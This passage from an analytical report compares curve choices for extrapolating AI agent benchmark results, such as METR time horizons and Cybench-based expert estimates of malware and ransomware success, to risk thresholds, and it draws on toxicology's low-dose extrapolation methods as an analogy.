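When k = 1, the Weibull curve is the same as Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The Weibull curve is a log-log link with the logarithm of task length as its predictor, so Hamilton's comparison of it with METR's logistic curve tests log-log against logit. A standard criterion of fit favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and the logistic curve for seven, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic.

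Ord conceded the point in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every model.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks also produces a falling hazard rate, so a falling rate does not prove that agents recover from mistakes as they work. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 4 hours, with a constant hazard rate in each group. The average success rate is 45% at one hour and 12.5% at eight hours. A single constant hazard rate that gave 45% at one hour would give only 0.2% at eight. Hamilton reads the low k as a sign that models get better during a task, but differences between tasks could explain it just as well.

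The practical dispute is about extreme success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and that the data do not show which curve is right. (Hamilton's text gives ratios of both 10 and 100 for a success rate of 99.9%, so one of the labels must be wrong.) The ratio depends heavily on the fitted slopes. The table below compares a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, a logistic curve that agrees with it at success rates of 20% and 80%, and a constant hazard rate with a half-life of one hour.

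| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| 9 minutes | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 0.000006% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| 100 hours | practically zero | 0.002% | 1.7% |

The 99% horizons for these curves are 3 seconds and 12 seconds. They differ by a factor of only 4, so Ord's factor of 20 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

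Hamilton and Ord care mostly about reliability, so they focus on short tasks and success rates near 100%. Inability claims with low thresholds depend on long tasks and success rates near zero, where the curves differ more. With a threshold of 1%, this agent would count as unable to do a 24-hour task under the Weibull curve but not under the logistic curve. At 100 hours, the two predictions differ by a factor of about 1,000. Using the logistic curve is more cautious here because its success rate falls as a power of task length, while the Weibull curve's falls much faster.

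More data of the same kind would do little to show which curve fits best. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 such tasks, ideally independent of one another. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could determine the result.

### Typical tasks and average tasks

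Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do.

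Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) models a task's difficulty as a function of its length plus a random amount. The success rate at a given length can then be defined in two ways. The *typical* rate is the success rate on a task of average difficulty for that length, and the *marginal* rate is the average success rate over all tasks of that length.

The two differ because the logistic curve is not a straight line. In the invented example below, half of the tasks at each length are 3 log-odds units easier than average and half are 3 units harder.

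| Log-odds at average difficulty | Typical rate | Easier half | Harder half | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| −2 | 12% | 73% | 0.7% | 37% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 12% | 0.03% | 6% |

An agent that is good at the average task does much worse on harder tasks but can do only slightly better on easier ones, because its success rate is already close to 100%. The reverse is true for a weak agent. Averaging over tasks therefore pulls every rate towards 50% and flattens the curve. In the last row, the marginal rate is nine times the typical rate. A developer who estimated the outcome rate for a target of average difficulty would badly underestimate the rate for an attacker who tries many targets, since most of the successes would come from the easy ones.

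Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because METR calculates something close to the typical rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, while Moss's model gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition because it fits each agent's logistic curve to all attempts at all tasks, so differences in difficulty already flatten the curve. Alex Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, agreed. Barry had built a model similar to Moss's and calculated the marginal rate explicitly, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry thought the likely explanation was that Moss included tasks whose lengths are only estimates, so errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty.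 Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time.

Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's method as typical, but still doubted that it corresponds exactly to the marginal rate. Kwa and Barry's argument is stronger, because a curve fitted to pass rates at each length estimates their average, as long as that average is roughly logistic. The reported factor of ten is therefore not a reliable correction to METR's numbers. Moss's distinction still matters for any model that estimates each task's difficulty separately, because its users have to average over the difficulties before comparing the result with a threshold.

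### Predictions beyond the fitted range

Moss's reanalysis also extrapolates over time, using four growth curves for the ability of AI agents that fit METR's data about equally well. If log horizons grow linearly, the 50% horizon reaches one month in about September 2028 and 125 years in about July 2032. If growth accelerates along a quadratic curve, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon.

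Studies of model training have more data for such comparisons, because developers can train small models cheaply and then check a large one. Researchers often assume that benchmark accuracy y follows

y = a · e^(cx) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close fit to this form in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

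Whether a task showed a clear trend also depended on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and a test of common sense had an irregular trend in one and a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. Another task showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar, but a clear trend in the other, where the models covered a wider range. Anchor studies with similar models could likewise mislead a developer into seeing no trend.

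The 39% figure measures how often fits were close and does not directly measure errors on held-out models. It is better evidence that no single formula suits most tasks, so a link function that works for one harmful task may fail for another.

Some of the irregularity may come from poor training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the text-prediction error of a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no regular curve. A rough curve appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256, though small errors still accumulated when they extrapolated the curve. Text-prediction error is more regular than task performance, but the experiment suggests that a developer should get the best performance out of every model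 in the anchor studies before concluding that the relation is irregular.

In May 2026, Patel, Reddy and colleagues tested extrapolation in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They fitted curves to the accuracy of one model, OLMo-3-7B, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks during its first 80,000 training steps, then predicted its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. They used training steps, the error on general text, and a proxy that measures how closely the model's predictions follow an expert's written solution, word by word.

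| Predictor | Curve | Average error | Largest error | Most accurate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on general text | exponential | 5.9 points | 13.1 points | 3 benchmarks |
| Log of training steps | sigmoid | 5.5 points | 12.9 points | 2 benchmarks |
| Match to expert solutions | power law | 2.4 points | 6.9 points | 5 benchmarks |

The power law looks best in this test, but its advantage could come from its predictor, since each curve used a different one. The proxy also had an advantage because Patel and colleagues chose it for each benchmark from a library of 80, by checking which one extrapolated best within the early data. Separating the effect of the curve from that of the predictor would take nine fits per benchmark, one for each combination of curve and predictor.

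The test does show that a curve can fit early data well and still forecast poorly. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, every curve explained more than 90% of the variance in the early data. At the final step, the power law was off by 0.3 percentage points and the exponential by 9.4. These results come from a single training run, in which successive versions of the model resemble each other far more than models from different developers do.

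### A forecast with a date on it

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the benchmark scores that leading AI agents would reach in January 2026. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other chatbots. They then used a sigmoid to convert the rating into a benchmark score.

They first tested six such methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the performance of newer ones. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid fitted directly to release dates. Replacing Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but fewer leading models had the necessary scores. Because all six methods end in a sigmoid, the test compares predictors and can't show whether a sigmoid works better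 than another curve.

| Benchmark | Forecast for a simple agent | Forecast for the best public agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | none |

The gap between 54% and 87% comes from the effort put into the software around the model, not from the curve. A developer who fitted a curve to results from a simple agent would have greatly underestimated what the same models could do with better tools.

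A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best SWE-bench score at about 75% around August 2025. This is a weak source, but that score is already well above the January 2026 forecast for simple agents. The best agents still had to gain 12 points by January to reach the higher forecast. Pimpale and colleagues fixed the sigmoid's ceiling at 100%, which is too high for a benchmark that rejects some working solutions. This error would make the forecast too high as scores approach the real limit.

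Progress on RE-Bench was abrupt. METR's March note lists four RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed them in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of attempts. These pass rates are not on the same scale as the forecast score of 0.73, so they do not show how far the forecast missed. But a curve that rises smoothly with release date cannot predict such a jump between consecutive models.

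Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, since most of the models in their data were built before developers began training models to reason at length. That change could invalidate the line that predicts ratings from dates, the sigmoid that predicts scores from ratings, or both. A single final score can't show which part failed, so developers who chain curves need to check each one against its own held-out results.

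## Published curves from benchmark scores to attack success

METR's curves relate one kind of test result to another. The closest published work to a curve from test results to successful attacks is *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), which takes its success rates from expert judgement. The team asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model of a given ability. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of AI risk.

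### Five points from a panel of experts

The measure of ability comes from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag hacking tasks. Each task has a first-solve time, the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks with first-solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task the model could solve. They assumed that the group had full access to the model and had already tricked its way into the company's systems. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the chance without a language model at 25%, and the experts received this number as a baseline.

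The workshop took two hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question, so the published data contain five complete sets of answers. The table shows the average revised estimates of these five experts.

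| First-solve time | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that saturates Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

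The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that capture-the-flag tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. More Cybench results could not settle this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies, instead of more puzzles.

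The five experts' estimates also provide less information than five independent ones would. On the hardest task, the three experts in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75% after their discussion, and both experts in Group B answered 38%, which looks more like two opinions than five. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

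The average estimate still dips slightly between the tasks with first-solve times of 42 and 123 minutes. One expert thought the longer task was more tedious than difficult and lowered the estimate from 45% to 40%. First-solve time is therefore a noisy predictor, like METR's task lengths.

### Refitting the estimates

The five averages are enough to compare a few curves. A least-squares line in minutes starts at 27.9% and rises by 5.2 percentage points per hour. A logistic curve in log minutes, fitted to the log-odds, is

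p = σ(−1.66 + 0.294 ln t)

where t is the first-solve time in minutes. The table adds a logistic curve in plain minutes and a logistic curve in log minutes with its floor at the 25% baseline.

| Curve | Largest miss at the five points | Reaches 50% at | Reaches 75% at | Prediction at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in minutes | 4.4 points | 4.2 hours | 9 hours | 154% |
| Logistic in minutes | 4.5 points | 4.2 hours | 9 hours | 99% |
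| Logistic in log minutes, 25% floor | 5.8 points | 4.4 hours | 25 hours | 74% |
| Logistic in log minutes | 8.4 points | 4.8 hours | 200 hours | 62% |

Between 7 and 330 minutes, the line and the logistic curve in log minutes differ by at most about six points. A developer with a 50% threshold would get nearly the same threshold score from all four curves, but with a 75% threshold, the highest of the four scores would be more than 20 times the lowest.

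The 24-hour column corresponds to the hardest Cybench task, which has a first-solve time of about 24 hours. Murray and colleagues left that task out because the longest tasks are less relevant to malware. The line fits the five points better than either curve in log minutes, but it predicts an impossible success rate at 24 hours. The logistic curve in log minutes gives a 16% chance of success with a model that can only solve one-minute tasks. This is below the baseline, which would mean that using a weak model lowers the chance of success. Adding the floor fixes this and raises the 24-hour prediction from 62% to 74%.

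Switching from log minutes to minutes, with the same link and no floor, changes the 24-hour prediction by 37 percentage points. The choice of experts matters about as much, since the logistic curve in log minutes predicts 75% when fitted to Group A alone and 39% when fitted to Group B.

All of these percentages are judgements, and nobody observed a group writing malware. The wet-laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did count actual successes, and there were far fewer than its panel of experts and forecasters had predicted. Cybersecurity experts may predict better or worse than that panel, but the spread of their answers can't reveal an error they all share.

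### From capability levels to a continuous function

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which breaks an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate most of these quantities at about five capability levels, each defined by the hardest benchmark task a model can solve. A model at a given level succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on all easier ones, and mostly fails on harder ones. The analyst can interpolate and extrapolate from these estimates to get a continuous function of capability.

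The description of this step does not prescribe a link function. The refit above suggests that this omission is harmless for interpolation but serious for extrapolation.

The methodology requires benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, because the benchmarks have to distinguish between models and the estimates are meant to cover models stronger than any that exist. Uplift studies can't cover those models because they can only test existing systems. Experts who are asked about a hypothetical model also have to extrapolate, but they do it in their heads, so nobody can inspect the curve they use.

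The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In practice, it uses a step function that assigns each real model to the nearest capability level below its score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks. If these were the 20 easiest, the hardest of them would have a first-solve time of 45 minutes. The closest task below it that human experts had rated has a first-solve time of 11 minutes, so the human version of the risk model places Sonnet 4.5 at the 11-minute level.

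Models also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 solved five tasks on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. SaferAI had ranked these tasks 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks sum to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 sum to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the report treats the 14th task as the hardest that o3 can solve. This understates o3's usefulness to an attacker who needs only the skills behind the 41st task.

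### Attack success at two capability levels

Human experts rated only one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 estimates per round, with reasons and uncertainty ranges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, describes the same bottleneck, noting that few people know both the risk domain and AI well enough.

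For the other scenarios, and for a second version of this one, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated experts against the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, which is a useful check but doesn't test their estimates of real attacks.

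The report gives these estimates of the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds, from simulated experts only:

| AI available to the attacker | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| Model that saturates both benchmarks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% |

The three columns describe uncertainty about a single capability level. The mode is the most likely value among 100,000 simulated draws, and the percentiles mark the ends of a 90% interval. The mode nearly triples between the two levels, but the intervals overlap almost entirely.

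These modes aren't comparable with the report's 6.4% estimate for attackers without AI, and comparing them would misleadingly suggest that AI makes the gang less successful. Murray and colleagues got 6.4% by multiplying the best estimates for the individual steps, leaving out the ransom negotiation. The most likely value of a product of uncertain numbers can be far below the product of their most likely values. Multiplying the modes for the same steps gives 11.0% with the models of late 2025 and 14.1% at saturation, a much smaller increase than the table suggests.

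Most of that increase comes from the steps that the risk model links to BountyBench, which are initial access, execution and privilege escalation. The model links lateral movement through the network and the final encryption step to Cybench. Changing only these two steps to their saturated values raises the product from 11.0% to 11.3%. A perfect Cybench score is therefore weak evidence of a more successful attacker in this model.

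Some estimates fall as capability rises. The most likely chance of success drops from 61% to 60% for the execution step and from 34% to 30% for extorting the ransom. These drops contradict the instruction that a stronger model can do everything a weaker one can. Fitting a curve that only rises would remove them, but the analyst would then be correcting the estimators' answers.

The team doesn't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. It checked the baseline estimates directly once, by replacing three of twelve probabilities with false values before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three false values. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues also proposes registering predictions before uplift studies, which would test the estimates against observed outcomes.

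### When models reach the end of Cybench

Cybench stopped meeting SaferAI's requirement within months. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it ran, on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the remaining tasks for technical reasons, so the result may not include the 24-hour task. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, up from 89% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too uninformative for the strongest models, and in September it reported results from four other cybersecurity tests for Mythos 5.1 instead.

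Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score, so any curve that predicts attack success from Cybench scores gives them the same success rate. They perform differently on harder tests. On CyberGym, where agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview turned four bugs into working exploits, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. That simulation had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview failed another simulation that involved industrial control systems.

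Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Models have also quickly saturated harder tests. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a newer version of Mythos has completed all the attack simulations of the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have also saturated the tasks the institute uses to measure time horizons for hacking.

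The malware curve gives only a lower bound on the success rate of a model that reliably solves the benchmark's hardest task, which is 330 minutes long. That bound is 58% using the experts' average, 72% using Group A's and 38% using Group B's. A lower bound can refute an inability claim but not support one. Both groups' averages would put the model above a 35% threshold, but the curve can't show whether it is above or below an 80% threshold.

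The curve remains usable for weaker models, such as small ones that people can download and run. If the hardest task that such a model reliably solves has a first-solve time of 40 minutes, the four fitted curves predict success rates between 31% and 36%. Even Group A's estimate for a 42-minute model is 42%. A developer with a 50% threshold could therefore make the inability claim without choosing between the curves, but would still have to trust the experts.

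## How toxicology extrapolates beyond its data

Toxicologists had to extrapolate from a few expensive studies long before AI developers did. To test whether a chemical causes cancer, they give it to groups of about 50 animals, at doses high enough for tumours to show up in such small groups. But regulators want to know, for example, which dose would give cancer to one person in a million. The dose corresponds to the proxy score, the share of animals with tumours corresponds to the outcome rate, and the tolerable risk corresponds to the threshold. That risk is usually far below the tumour rates observed in the animals.

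Toxicologists also use many of the same curves, including probit and logit links with the logarithm of the dose as predictor. Another is the *one-hit* curve, 1 − e^(−λd), where d is the dose and λ is the expected number of cancer-causing events per unit of dose. This is the complementary log-log link with log dose as predictor and a slope of 1.

### Two formulas for the same mice

A committee of the US National Academies showed how far two models that fit the same data well can disagree. The data come from mice that ate food with up to 50 parts per million (ppm) of the termite poison chlordane. In 1988 Thorslund and Charnley fitted a model in which normal cells turn into intermediate cells, some of which later become cancerous. They assumed that chlordane makes the intermediate cells divide faster, and chose a formula for how the division rate rises with the dose. The committee then tried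 a slightly different formula.

| Dose | Male mice with liver tumours | Predicted, original formula | Predicted, committee's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 33 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 ppm | 5 of 55 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 25 ppm | 41 of 52 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 50 ppm | 32 of 39 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

Below the tested doses, the two formulas give very different estimates of the risk that chlordane adds to the background rate.

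| Dose | Added risk, original formula | Added risk, committee's formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ppm | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 38 |
| 0.1 ppm | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 24,000 |
| 0.01 ppm | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 million |

A regulator who tolerates an added risk of one in a million would allow about 0.5 ppm under the original formula and about 0.003 ppm under the committee's. The standard procedure of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the time, which uses an upper limit on the risk instead of a best estimate, would allow about 0.00002 ppm.

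With the original formula, the added risk falls with the fourth power of the dose, because Thorslund and Charnley set an exponent to 4 by analogy with other biological responses, but with the committee's formula it falls almost in proportion to the dose. At 0.1 ppm and below, the two cell-division rates differ only in the sixth decimal place, and the committee thought it highly unlikely that anyone could ever measure such a difference. The committee concluded that tumour counts like these cannot determine the curve's shape at low doses.

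Toxicologists who added biological detail to their models still had to choose a curve, but now for cell division instead of tumours, and they had no data at all to guide that choice. Crump, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?*, found that such models had not made predictions of human risk at low doses more reliable.

Simpler curves also give different predictions at low doses. The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation* fits probit and logit curves in log dose to the effect of dioxin on the weight of the thymus, an organ of the immune system. At a very low daily dose, the probit curve predicts a weight loss of 0.19% in female rats and the logit curve predicts 0.87%. For male rats, the predictions are 0.0004% and 0.02%, which differ by a factor of 50.

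Sampling error can be even larger. In the same chapter, a logit curve fitted to data on brain lesions in rats gives a best estimate of 3.3 in 100,000 for the risk from a low dose of the disinfectant hexachlorophene. Even assuming the curve is correct, the 95% interval runs from 3 in 100 million to 9.5%.

The method for calculating an upper limit can also matter. Bailer and Smith (1994), in *Estimating Upper Confidence Limits for Extra Risk in Quantal Multistage Models*, applied two methods to the same curve and the same data on heart tumours in mice that had breathed butadiene. One method allowed for a small linear effect that the data could not rule out, while the other refitted the curve to simulated repetitions of the experiment and found almost no linear effect. The two upper limits differed by a factor of 27 at 2 ppm and 2,726 at 0.02 ppm. For lung tumours, which rose in a nearly straight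 line with the dose, the methods agreed to within about 10%.

### The argument for a straight line

Since the data could not determine the shape of the curve at low doses, Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, tried to derive it from the way cancer develops. Animals and people get cancer even without the chemical in question. If the chemical speeds up some of the processes that already cause these cancers, the cancer rate at dose d is

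I(d) = I₁ + H(D₀ + βd)

Here I₁ is the rate from unrelated causes, and D₀ is the background that acts through the same processes as the chemical, expressed as a dose. The factor β converts the chemical's dose to the same units, and the function H gives the cancer rate for the combined dose. Over a short distance, a smooth curve is close to its tangent, so for small d

I(d) ≈ I(0) + βH′(D₀) · d

The added risk is therefore proportional to the dose, provided that H has a positive slope at D₀.

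Suppose the cancer rate is the square of the combined dose. Without a background, doses of 0.1 and 0.01 add 0.01 and 0.0001 to the rate, so a tenfold cut in the dose cuts the added rate a hundredfold. With a background dose of 1, they add 0.21 and 0.0201, so the same cut reduces the added rate only about tenfold. This is because the chemical's dose now starts where the curve is already rising, instead of at its flat bottom.

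The argument requires the chemical to share a mechanism with the background, but the doses don't have to add exactly. It also fails if H has a threshold above the background. Crump and colleagues answer that cancers start in single cells, which are unlikely to all have the same threshold. If the cells' thresholds are spread over a range that includes the background, the risk to the whole animal still rises linearly with dose.

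They also calculated the approximation's error in models where a cell must undergo several changes to become cancerous. A line drawn from the control group to a dose that doubles the cancer rate overstates the added risk at low doses by at most 44%, however many changes are necessary. If the tested dose multiplies the rate by 101, the line can overstate the added risk by a factor of 22. The approximation is therefore worst for cancers that almost never occur without the chemical.

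Crump and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a shared mechanism can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude. They apply their argument mainly to chemicals that permanently alter individual cells, and leave open whether it holds for indirect causes, such as a diet that changes gut bacteria.

Experts disagree about whether to use straight-line extrapolation to low doses for diseases other than cancer. According to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, most experts at one workshop favoured it unless there was enough evidence to choose another model. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) take the opposite view in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*.

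### Lines that underestimate the risk

A straight line from the tested dose to zero, often called conservative, overestimates risk only if the real curve bends upward between them. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, found a case where it bends downward. They gave mice a single dose of a carcinogen, followed in some groups by a promoter, a substance that helps altered cells grow into tumours. In those groups, cutting the carcinogen dose thirtyfold reduced the effect only threefold, because even the low doses nearly saturated the skin's response. A line from the highest dose to zero would predict a thirtyfold reduction, underestimating the risk at the lower dose by a factor of ten.

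The one-hit curve levels off at high doses, but not enough to prevent this error. If 90% of the mice had tumours at the highest dose and 30% had them at one-thirtieth of that dose, a one-hit curve fitted to the result at the highest dose would predict only 7% at the lower one.

An early method based on the probit curve was also less cautious than it looked. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *Safety testing of carcinogenic agents*, proposed treating a dose as virtually safe if its estimated risk was at most one in 100 million. To be cautious, they used a very shallow slope and a 99% confidence limit. But even with a shallow slope, a probit curve in log dose becomes extremely flat near zero, as Crump (2018) points out in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*. In Crump's example, the Mantel-Bryan limit is above the EPA's linear limit at risks greater than about one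 in 100,000 but falls far below it at smaller risks.

Linear extrapolation can lead to very strict limits even on a substance that caused no detectable harm in testing. Crump and colleagues imagined a nearly ideal experiment in which the test substance made up 10% of the animals' diet and caused no detectable cancer. This result would rule out an added risk above about 1%. To guarantee a risk below one in 100 million, linear extrapolation would still limit the substance to 100 parts per billion of the diet. They considered this bleak, but did not think the probit curve should be adopted just because its results were more convenient.

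### Points of departure

Regulators now usually separate the part of the curve that the data support from the part that they don't. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an *extra risk* that the experiment can measure, usually 10%. Extra risk is (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)), where P(d) is the share of animals with tumours at dose d. It is the chance of a tumour in an animal that would not otherwise have had one.
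2. Fit a curve to the data and find the dose that causes this extra risk.
3. Take the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose as the *point of departure*.
4. Below the point of departure, either draw a straight line to zero added risk or divide the dose by safety factors.

The first three steps come from Crump's *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (1984). An extra risk of 1% to 10% is close to what an experiment can measure, so the result depends little on the choice of curve. The two chlordane formulas differ by a factor of 22 million at 0.01 ppm, but at 5 ppm they predict tumour rates of 10.0% and 10.4%.

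Crump's method was meant to replace the *no-observed-effect level*, which is usually the highest tested dose without a statistically significant effect. Small studies miss more effects and so tend to produce higher no-effect levels, which rewards companies for weak experiments. Crump's method uses a lower confidence limit, so a larger study tends to raise the permitted dose.

The fourth step affects the result much more than the choice of curve. If the point of departure is 20 mg at an extra risk of 10%, a straight line gives a dose of 0.0002 mg for a risk of one in a million. Dividing by a safety factor of 100 instead gives 0.2 mg, 1,000 times as high.

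Two assessments of the flame retardant tetrabromobisphenol A show the same effect with real data. According to *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A*, the two assessments fitted different curves to the same tumour data and got points of departure of 103 and 126.6 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, about 20% apart. The first assumed a threshold and got a safe intake of 20 mg a day. The second extrapolated in a straight line to a tolerable risk of one in 100,000 and got 0.22 mg a day, about 90 times less.

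Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines for carcinogens, assessors choose an extrapolation method based on how the chemical causes cancer. The preferred method is a biological model, if a suitable one exists. Otherwise, assessors calculate a point of departure and extrapolate linearly below it if the mechanism suggests a linear response or is unknown. They can use safety factors instead if there is good evidence that the mechanism is nonlinear. Crump found in 2018 that most of the agency's cancer assessments still followed procedures similar to those it had introduced more than 40 years earlier.

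The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also prefers this kind of point of departure to the no-effect level (*Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, 2009). For carcinogens that damage DNA, European regulators generally divide the point of departure by people's actual exposure to get a *margin of exposure*, rather than extrapolating along a line to lower doses. Idahosa-Taylor (2012), in *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships*, reports that a margin above 10,000 counts as a low concern. The margin is not meant to measure risk, but if the point of departure is the dose with a 10% risk, and risk below it is proportional to dose, a margin of 10,000 means a risk of one in 100,000.

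### Averaging over models

The second step still requires a curve, and regulators can avoid relying on a single one by averaging several, as Draper did for the Challenger data. A common method gives curve i the weight

wᵢ = e^(−AICᵢ/2) / Σⱼ e^(−AICⱼ/2)

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so curves that fit well with few parameters get the most weight. The analyst then reads the point of departure from the averaged curve. EFSA's 2022 guidance recommends model averaging with Bayesian weights, which also reflect prior beliefs. *Application of Benzo(a)pyrene and Coal Tar Tumor Dose–Response Data* describes an Australian method that fits several curves to reduce the bias from any single one.

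Averaging works well near the data, where the curves are similar, but it can hide their disagreement far below the data. The two chlordane formulas would get weights of about 51% and 49%, because their log-likelihoods for the male mice differ by only about 0.02. As with Draper's O-ring models, the weights reflect only how well the formulas predict the observed results, and that is not evidence about the risk at 0.01 ppm.

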